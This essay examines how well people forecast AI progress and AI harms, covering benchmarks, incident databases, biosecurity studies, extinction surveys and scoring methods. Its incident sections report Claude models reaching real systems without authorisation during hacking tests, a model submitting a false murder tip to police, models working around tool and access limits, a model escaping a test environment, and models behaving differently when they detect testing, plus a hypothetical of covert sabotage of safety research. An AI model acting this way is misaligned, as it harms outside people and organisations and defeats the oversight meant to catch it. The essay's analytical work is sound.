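Forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress on precise questions about capability. They did so for all four tournament outcomes, four of the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey (though two only narrowly), the programming test, METR's time horizon and the Millennium problems. SWE-bench Verified is the main exception.

Well-known individuals tend to make the opposite mistake. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four gave dates that were too early, including claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is tiny, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are the most likely to be exaggerated. Still, this record is a good reason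 not to replace the panel's forecasts with those of company leaders, even though Hassabis's remark turned out to be a useful clue.

Forecasters can correct for a run of errors in one direction, as critics of the Bank of England's inflation forecasts argued. AI forecasters could likewise raise their forecasts by their average recent error, but they could then overshoot when progress slows, or react too strongly to a single event. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, prediction-market odds that another Millennium problem, P versus NP, would be settled before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks the earlier 5% was too low.

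There is no good evidence that the errors are shrinking. Showing that they are would require similar forecasters to answer similar questions over the same forecasting horizon for several years. The 2025 survey was encouraging, but the panel later misjudged the programming test and the time horizon, after the institute had published its finding that forecasters underestimated AI in the tournament.

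Data quality makes a clearer difference. The 2025 forecasts were at most about five months behind events when forecasters had a series of past scores to extend. The estimate for the Riemann hypothesis, which had no such series, was off by about nine years. Epoch AI also suspects that forecasts of real-world effects were worse in 2025 partly because forecasters had less good data to extrapolate. But good data help only if forecasters use them, as the panel's forecast of METR's time horizon shows. Simple trend extrapolation beat individual forecasters in the tournament, so a panel might do better if its members started from the trend and had to justify any departure from it.

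### Where forecasts stood in November 2026

Forecasts of more distant milestones still differ by decades, partly because people are forecasting different things. The table includes three people who published new forecasts in November 2026. Digg reported the forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published his in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and the researcher Ege Erdil gave his in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

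| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
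| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a top-10% professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Legg and Erdil could both be right, because an AI with the mental abilities of a typical person could exist in 2027 but not automate the whole economy until 2040. The panel's date can't be compared directly with the others because it assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 50% in roughly 2057.

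Some of the disagreement is real, because Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field about 20 years before the panel expects it to outperform a top-10% professional on most tasks, which is an easier milestone. The panel made its forecast before the autumn's results in mathematics, which were a major reason for Patel's change of mind. Patel had earlier argued that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but were becoming useful only at the slower pace that people with long timelines expected.

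Erdil's longer timeline depends on a similar distinction. According to Epoch AI, he and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with much shorter timelines, differ mainly over how much one can infer from benchmark scores about progress towards human-level AI. Erdil could therefore accept every benchmark forecast in the 2025 survey and still expect human-level AI to be far off. Revenue is harder for him to dismiss because it measures what people will pay for AI, and in 2025 it grew faster than even a group with short timelines expected.

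## Forecasting harm from AI: where feedback runs out

Forecasters who misjudged the 2025 benchmarks found out within a year. Forecasts of harm from AI vary much more in how soon they resolve, and nobody will ever be able to score some of them. They fall into four kinds:

- Frequent incidents, such as deepfake scams or collisions involving self-driving cars.
- Dangerous-capability thresholds, such as a model becoming able to help a novice make a biological weapon. These resolve when someone tests the model or its developer announces a result.
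- Rare large disasters, such as an AI-assisted epidemic that kills 100,000 people.
- Extinction or permanent loss of control, after which people could never again correct or shut down AI systems.

The table gives rough ratings on the conditions that mattered most in other fields.

| Kind of forecast | Outcomes to learn from | Observability | Chance of tracing and fixing errors | Stability | Reflexivity |
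|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent incidents | Hundreds a year | Partial, with patchy reporting | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Capability thresholds | A few a year | Good for test scores, poor for real-world effects | Moderate | Low, and developers can redefine them | Moderate |
| Rare large disasters | Few or none a decade | Poor | Very low | Low | Possibly strong |
| Extinction or permanent loss of control | At most one | Almost none | None | Unknown | Possibly strong |

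### Frequent incidents

Human editors at the AI Incident Database review reports of harm and near-harm involving AI. They recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). An OECD monitor that automatically collects news stories in many languages counted 435 in January 2026 alone.

A forecaster who predicts next year's count will therefore get an answer. But a count doesn't measure risk, because it combines three things:

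recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share recorded

The database's count of incidents rose by 55% in 2025. Assuming editors recorded the same share of incidents as the year before, harm per use fell by 22% if the use of AI doubled, but rose by 29% if use grew by 20%.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked the database's self-driving incidents, which come from the media, against a better record. Companies that test self-driving cars in California must report every collision and the number of miles driven. The monthly correlation between the two sources was only 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a significant correlation. The database never had more than four self-driving incidents in a month, and counts that small are too noisy to follow any trend closely. Incidents per mile appeared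 to fall while the raw count stayed flat, but the fall was not statistically significant.

People also disagree about what an incident is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in databases and laws. California's law can treat a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. The European Union's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has happened. There is no agreed rule on whether a faulty model that harms a thousand people has caused one incident or a thousand.

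Incidents can be miscounted even when the definition is fixed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that the OECD monitor can split one incident into several entries when news coverage continues for months. The paper still treats the databases' counts as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so many incidents go unreported.

Forecasts of cybercrime losses are easier to score, because the FBI publishes a figure every year. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of its expert panel from May and June 2026. The median expert predicted losses of $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. But the FBI's total includes crimes that did not involve AI, so a forecaster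 whose prediction is wrong won't know whether they misjudged AI or ordinary fraud.

### Dangerous-capability thresholds

AI Digest's survey for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. Under the company's 2023 framework, each area of risk was low, medium, high or critical. Epoch AI reports these results:

| Area | Change | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
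| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI removed the category |

The three forecasts that resolved have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. But three related questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

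A model could reach the "high" level for biological and similar weapons either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training create a threat at all. Many forecasters argued that models would struggle to devise new kinds of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. Their error may have been to underestimate how much models could help people with little training.

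The persuasion question shows a weakness of the whole method. The company that builds the models also defines the levels, decides when a model has reached one, and can drop a category, whereas earthquake researchers fix the rules before a test begins.

#### The 2025 biosecurity study

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts of both capability and harm. The participants were 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. They estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

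The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The researchers then asked how this would change if AI had reached certain capabilities. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in virus experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

Most participants expected AI to reach this threshold after 2030. The researchers checked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. Most of them were therefore wrong about the capability by more than five years, but this doesn't show whether the participants were right that reaching the threshold would multiply the risk of an epidemic by five.

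#### Why a capability is not a harm

To cause an epidemic on purpose, someone must want to do it, get useful help from a model, obtain materials, succeed in the laboratory and release the pathogen. A written test measures only some of these steps, and precautions can also act on the others. The experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material.

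A randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site tested the laboratory step directly. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet and the rest could also use language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the results:

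| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters underestimated how soon a model would do well on a virology test but overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory trial. The trial is weak evidence about the size of the effect, because its percentages correspond to only about five people in one group and four in the other. It also used models from mid-2025, which are far behind the best current models.

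The same forecasters estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined slightly more broadly than in the earlier study. Their median was 0.3%, although o3 had already crossed the threshold that forecasters in the earlier study expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two studies asked different people, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that forecasters put less weight on a test score once a model has achieved it. After learning the trial's results, the 65 who answered again lowered their median to 0.2%.

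They also expected outbreak risk to rise less than proportionally with laboratory success. If a future trial found that 25% of novices with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, the median forecast of outbreak risk would roughly double, to 0.7%.

### Rare large disasters

Suppose 2028 passes without a human-caused epidemic. A forecast of 0.3% gave that outcome a probability of 0.997, and a forecast of 1.5% gave it 0.985. The natural logarithm of their ratio measures how strongly the quiet year favours the lower forecast:

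ln(0.997 / 0.985) = 0.012

For the evidence to favour one forecast by 20 to 1, their log-likelihoods must differ by ln 20, or about 3.0. If the risk stayed the same every year, it would take about 250 years without a human-caused epidemic to favour the lower forecast that strongly. One such epidemic would favour the higher forecast by five to one, but investigators would first have to establish that people caused it.

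Smaller disasters could provide evidence sooner. In the 2026 survey of the expert panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives roughly a 31% chance of such an event by 2035.

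Even then, people might disagree about whether AI caused the event. Forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and in such events several things usually go wrong at once. Some panel members argued that AI is becoming so involved in every way a catastrophe could happen that it is hard to imagine one without it. If they are right, it will eventually be impossible to distinguish disasters by whether AI caused them.

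Survey results also vary widely with the definitions used. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years for 18 of 24 risks. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

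By contrast, the panel's answers imply only about a 16% chance of any AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2031. Saeri and colleagues set a much higher threshold of a million deaths, and the same $100 billion threshold for cost. But they also counted "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", which nobody could resolve by looking up a figure. Counting those impacts may explain part of the gap, and the rest could come from differences in who took part or how they answered.

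#### Extrapolating from small events to large ones

Seismologists use the Gutenberg–Richter law to estimate the rate of large earthquakes from the rate of small ones. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from AI as Normal Technology, explains that astronomers do something similar for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know how impact energy relates to frequency, and can estimate the energy that would cause a global catastrophe.

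No equivalent law links small AI incidents to large disasters. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers extrapolating from deaths caused by AI, as researchers have done with terrorist attacks. There have been too few deaths to establish a trend. Even a reliable trend would describe today's systems, while most of the concern is about much more capable ones.

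### Estimates of extinction

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. They also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. A summary that Hadshar wrote with the tournament's organisers gives the medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

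| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Experts also disagreed among themselves. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%.

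In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views, despite rewards for persuasion. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because outcomes could not prove them wrong for decades.

Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. This comparison is rough, because the follow-up question did not specify AI as the cause of extinction, but it suggests that the groups disagree mostly about what would happen after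 AGI arrived.

Estimates can also depend on whether a question asks for odds or percentages. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds. An institute staff member thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but the tournament did not test this.

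#### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

Accuracy on shorter-term questions has not shown which group to trust about long-run risks. After 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their views on long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This doesn't prove that skill is irrelevant to long-run forecasts. With only 38 questions, luck affects each person's score, which hides part of any real relationship:

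measured correlation ≈ true correlation × √(share of score differences due to lasting skill)

If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15. But even a stronger correlation would not settle the matter, because skill at predicting benchmark scores may not carry over to predicting how AGI would behave. The AI experts were less surprised by recent progress than the superforecasters were, which is a reason to take their timelines more seriously, but most of the disagreement about extinction is not about timelines.

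### The arithmetic of a single world

Suppose humanity survives to 2100. The superforecasters' median gave survival a probability of 0.9962 and the experts' gave it 0.97, so the evidence for the lower estimate is

ln(0.9962 / 0.97) = 0.027

Someone who had thought the two estimates equally credible would now favour the superforecasters' estimate by only 50.7% to 49.3%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would require observing about 112 independent worlds like ours and finding that all of them survived.

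Checking more often would not help. Each year without extinction slightly favours the lower estimate, but the evidence from all the years to 2100 still adds up to 0.027, because those years are parts of a single outcome rather than separate outcomes like each day's weather.

Extinction would favour the experts' estimate by about eight to one, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts. People can score them only if humanity survives, and then the lowest forecast always gets the best score. A forecaster who honestly says 3% would get a Brier score of 0.0009, and could improve it to zero by saying 0%. People might survive a permanent loss of control, but they could not easily prove that it was permanent.

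The tournament's organisers therefore rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-run forecasts instead. The best fifth of superforecasters at this task gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the best fifth of experts gave 0.24%. These figures might be more accurate, but the second comes from only five people. Superforecasters also did better than experts at the task mainly because they predicted other superforecasters well, and superforecasters are a small community whose members often talk to one another.

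#### Detecting exaggerated small risks

In an essay for AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that ordinary track records cannot reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. The first reports it exactly, while the second does the same but never gives a figure below 1%. They answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better Brier score.

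That figure depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability below 1%, fewer than a thousand questions would be enough. Organisers could therefore find out whether someone exaggerates small risks in general, but not whether that person exaggerates the risk of extinction from AI, which may be unlike the events in the questions.

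### Forecasts and tests that affect the result

A warning about AI can lead governments and companies to take precautions that prevent the harm. Some members of the expert panel expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds.

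Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. The company had earlier held back its Mythos model voluntarily. If no disaster follows such measures, nobody can easily tell whether they prevented one or the danger was small, much as nobody can count the recessions that central banks prevented.

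Tests have a related weakness, because a model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past events, a reliable theory or a good track record, and that none of these is available for extinction from AI. They accept that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, but they want governments to be able to explain the probability behind any burdensome restriction to the people it burdens.

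Their point about past events is well supported. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried different ways of choosing and combining comparable cases, and got starting estimates for extinction caused by AGI by 2070 that ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. A method whose results vary this much can't settle a dispute between estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to enter the field. They also argue that some scoring rules heavily penalize giving a tiny probability to something that happens, so uncertain forecasters may choose the high end of their range. This second argument is weaker. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% has an overall probability of about 5%, so reporting that seemingly high figure isn't a bias.

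Hickman (2024), in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that the sceptics make forecasts too. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Hickman asks how much the risk would increase, and points out that people interpret words such as "negligible" very differently. Stating a number makes disagreements clearer and lets others see how a forecaster responds to new evidence.

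Hickman's example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Forecasters on Metaculus put its probability at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still saying it would not happen. This is good evidence for using probabilities in geopolitics, but it doesn't show that anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction is accurate, because the Ukraine question resolved within months and the forecasters had a record on similar questions.

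Hickman is right, however, that a decision implies something about the probability. If a precaution costs C and removes a share r of the risk of a disaster that would cost L, it is worth taking on average when the probability of the disaster is above

C / (r × L)

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion, and a rule costing $10 billion would halve its probability. The rule is worthwhile if the probability without the rule is above 0.2%. A government that accepts these figures but rejects the rule is acting as if the probability were lower.

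The unreliability of the estimates matters if this break-even point falls between them. At 0.2%, a government would adopt the rule whether it believed 0.38% or 3%. If the rule cost $100 billion, the break-even point would be 2%, and the choice would depend on which estimate was right. No track record can yet show that.

The formula also fails if extinction counts as an infinite loss, since any probability above zero would then justify any sacrifice to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. Treating the loss as finite avoids that conclusion, but people who value future generations differently could still reach opposite decisions from the same probability.

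## Building the missing conditions for AI forecasting

Institutions can create some of the conditions that AI forecasting lacks, as governments did for weather when they paid for satellites. For capability, the main gaps are a continuous record and scoring rules that nobody can change afterwards. Forecasters of harm also lack outcomes to learn from, so their evidence has to come from events smaller than disasters, from tests and from other people's judgement.

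### Standing sets of short questions

Forecasters would find out sooner whether they were right if an organiser asked the same questions every quarter, with the same wording and horizon. For example, it could ask how far the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise in the next 90 days. It could then track from year to year how well forecasters did compared with a trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute comes close, because it surveys largely the same expert panel every month, but its first three surveys each had a different theme.

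The number of questions needed to tell two forecasters apart is roughly

questions needed = (2 × spread / gap)²

The gap is the average difference between their Brier scores, and the spread is the standard deviation of that difference across questions. If the gap is 0.02 and the spread is 0.2, the organiser needs 400 questions, which takes two years at 50 a quarter.

That estimate assumes the questions are independent, and AI questions rarely are, because one strong new model can settle many at once. If questions come in batches of 20 that depend on the same model releases, and the score differences within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The organiser would then need 1,160 questions, which would take almost six years. Adding questions on unrelated subjects therefore helps more than adding benchmarks.

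The intelligence tournament is the best evidence for this remedy, since researchers found better methods within a few years of starting to score forecasts. But results on short-term questions mostly show who is good at short-term forecasting. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the questions that had resolved did not show whose extinction forecasts to trust.

### A testing centre for AI forecasts

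AI forecasters could also copy CSEP, the earthquake project that locks forecasts before the outcomes exist. For each new model, a centre would publish the list of tests, the scoring rule and the baseline. People and programs would then submit forecasts, which the centre would lock before an evaluator ran the tests. This would also stop developers from skewing the record by announcing only their best results.

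Schoenberg and Schorlemmer think this design keeps overfitting to a minimum, but they describe problems that an AI centre would also face. A model can win for five years by luck, and seismologists never agreed on which version of ETAS, their standard model, should be the baseline. An AI centre would have to choose among trend lines, since METR's published doubling times range from 3.6 to seven months, and a forecaster could look skilful against one trend line and useless against another. The centre should therefore fix its baseline in advance.

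They also want a measure of how a forecast's value changes with its horizon, and graphics that show where one model beats another. An AI centre could collect forecasts one, three and twelve months before each test and report separate scores for mathematics, software and other kinds of task. That would help forecasters find the sources of their errors, which CSEP's overall scores rarely do.

The centre would still depend on access. Only a few leading models come out each year, and some forecasters may work for the companies that build them. Governments also test models, and if they kept those tests secret, forecasters would learn from a biased sample. Suppose a government privately tests ten models, three fail, and their developers repair them before release. The public sees ten safe models and can't tell whether any had been dangerous. A government that can't publish details could still publish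 how many models it tested and how many were changed as a result, or let the centre score sealed forecasts privately.

### Incident reports with a denominator

An incident count is a poor measure of risk unless someone also reports the amount of use that produced it. AI companies have begun to publish such figures. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Willison (2026) quotes the total as 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the incidents.

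Anthropic later found a fourth incident and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published figures from its own test of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

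| What was counted | Count | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs involved in the first three incidents | 6 | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 23,501 |
| Incidents in the wider search | 4 | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions in the AISI test | 9 | 43 test runs | 1 in 5 |

The highest rate is about 25 million times the lowest. Some of this gap reflects differences in the models and in what counts as an incident, but most of it probably comes from differences in the denominators. AISI had given the model a hacking challenge, deliberately turned on internet access and used a version without the usual safeguards. Most of the 481 million transcripts presumably gave a model no chance to break into anything.

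The most useful denominator is therefore the number of opportunities, meaning runs in which the model could have caused that kind of harm. A forecaster can multiply the rate per opportunity by the number of opportunities expected next year. That rate is still imprecise with only 43 runs, since the 95% range for the true rate would be about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent.

#### The October 2026 report

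In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases in four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

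The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It briefed the White House and notified the government agencies involved, but it did not name the affected organisations and withheld some details, partly to avoid exposing their vulnerabilities. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the severity ratings harder for outsiders to check.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model submitted it on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. The model had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

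Detection took 72 days, and notification took another nine. Delays like this make recent months look safer than they were. If half of all incidents were discovered within 72 days, and each undiscovered incident had the same chance of discovery every day, only about 25% would be discovered within 30 days. Five known incidents from a month ago would then imply about 20 in total. A forecaster needs many detection dates to make this correction, and companies could publish them without naming anyone.

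#### Estimating what nobody found

Some incidents never come to light. Anthropic's first search in July missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and the company noticed them only while preparing files to share with METR. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The same method works for incidents:

estimated total = found by first search × found by second search / found by both

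If an automated scan finds 60 incidents, human reviewers find 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 90. The two searches together found 70, so about 20 remain undetected. The estimate is too low if both searches miss the same subtle cases, which is likely when one AI model reviews the work of another from the same company.

Disclosures also come in clusters. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment. One of the incidents Anthropic found dated from January. A count of incidents by publication date would show a sudden rise in the summer, partly because companies had started looking for them.

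### Learning from near-misses

Nuclear regulators and airlines have so few major accidents that they study events that could have become one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates, for each serious fault at a reactor, the chance that further failures would have damaged the core. In aviation, NASA runs a confidential system through which pilots and others report mistakes, with some protection from penalties. Near-misses supply the outcomes that rare disasters can't:

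expected accidents = sum of each near-miss's chance of becoming an accident

Suppose there are ten near-misses in a year that each had a 0.1% chance of becoming an accident, and two that each had a 2% chance. These chances add up to 0.05 expected accidents a year, which implies about one accident every 20 years. The two serious cases account for four-fifths of that total, so investigators can start with them.

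The Philadelphia tip was a near-miss in this sense. The police department's website flagged it as spam, and homicide detectives never received it. If the filter catches 90% of such messages, one in ten would reach a detective. But the police did not explain why the filter caught this one, so nobody outside the department can estimate the actual rate.

AI incidents are harder to analyse than reactor faults because nuclear engineers have measured how often pumps and valves fail, while the chance that a model would have gone on to do serious damage is mostly a guess. Near-misses can also share a cause. All four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Because the four incidents share a cause, they are closer to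 one observation than four for forecasting what other companies' tests will produce.

AI researchers have one advantage in that they can replay an incident with a newer model, much as weather centres re-run forecasts for past dates. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates the company found concerning. They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the replay can't show how often they would do the same if they believed the systems were real.

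### Conditional trees

Some early events would change people's estimates of long-run risk a great deal, and forecasters can score predictions of those events within a few years. To build a conditional tree, forecasters start from the long-run question and identify the early event that would change the answer most. They then do the same on each branch.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%. The proposed indicator is whether, before 2030, a model secretly sabotages its developer's safety research on a large scale. The forecaster gives this a 20% chance, and would raise the catastrophe estimate to 9% if it happened and lower it to 1.5% if it didn't. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 1.5% = 3%.

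One way to value the indicator is the average squared change it would cause:

value = Σ chance of each result × (revised estimate − current estimate)²

Here the value is 0.2 × 0.06² + 0.8 × 0.015², or 0.0009. If the conditional estimates are right, the indicator should improve the forecaster's expected Brier score on the long-run question by the same amount. An indicator that fully revealed the answer would have a value of 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.0291, so this one provides about 3% of the maximum.

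Most questions have a much lower value than this one. Suppose a benchmark result has an even chance of happening, and the estimate would move to 3.5% or 2.5% depending on whether it happens. The value of that question is 0.000025, a thirty-sixth as much, even though its outcome is more uncertain.

Indicators can also test two opposing views. If worried experts give the sabotage a 40% chance and sceptics give it 10%, its occurrence would shift the odds fourfold towards the worried experts' view. If it doesn't happen, the odds would shift towards the sceptics' view by a factor of 1.5 (0.9 / 0.6). A century without extinction would shift the odds by less than 3%.

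In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach. Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much the answers would change their view of extinction risk. By their estimates, the average question that would resolve by 2030 was about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. This result comes from only eight people and reflects expected rather than actual changes in their views.

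The biosecurity forecasts suggest that people may not change their minds as they expect to, but different people answered before and after the virology result. Organisers should therefore ask the same people again after an indicator resolves. This would only check whether forecasters are consistent, because nobody can score forecasts of how the indicator is linked to the catastrophe.

Questions about capability may also be the wrong indicators. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about growth and employment under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Disagreements about extinction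 in the 2022 tournament had much the same source. A tree made of benchmark scores would therefore leave most of either dispute unresolved.

### Forecasts conditional on a policy

As with recessions, forecasts conditional on a policy partly address reflexivity. Karger and colleagues asked how six policies would affect economic output and the share of adults in the labour force, both in general and if AI progress is rapid. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected labour force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Such forecasts let a government see what people expect from a policy before choosing it.

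Besides leaving half of the forecasts unresolved, this approach can mislead, because governments tend to act when the danger is greatest. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with a 10% chance of disaster, or safe, with a 1% chance. A law would halve the risk in either case. Governments pass it 80% of the time in the dangerous world and 20% of the time in the safe one. Then

chance of disaster with the law = 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 4.1%

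chance of disaster without it = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

Both forecasts are correct, yet together they make a law that halves the risk look harmful. Organisers can avoid this by asking forecasters directly for the policy's effect, as Karger and colleagues did, but then nobody can observe the answer.

Where randomised trials are possible, they solve both problems. The trial of novices in a virus laboratory, for example, showed forecasters how wrong they had been about both groups. Companies could introduce a safeguard for a random half of users and ask people to predict the difference between the two halves. Governments cannot run such a trial on a treaty, or on a law that covers every developer.

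### Scoring questions that cannot resolve soon

#### Reciprocal scoring

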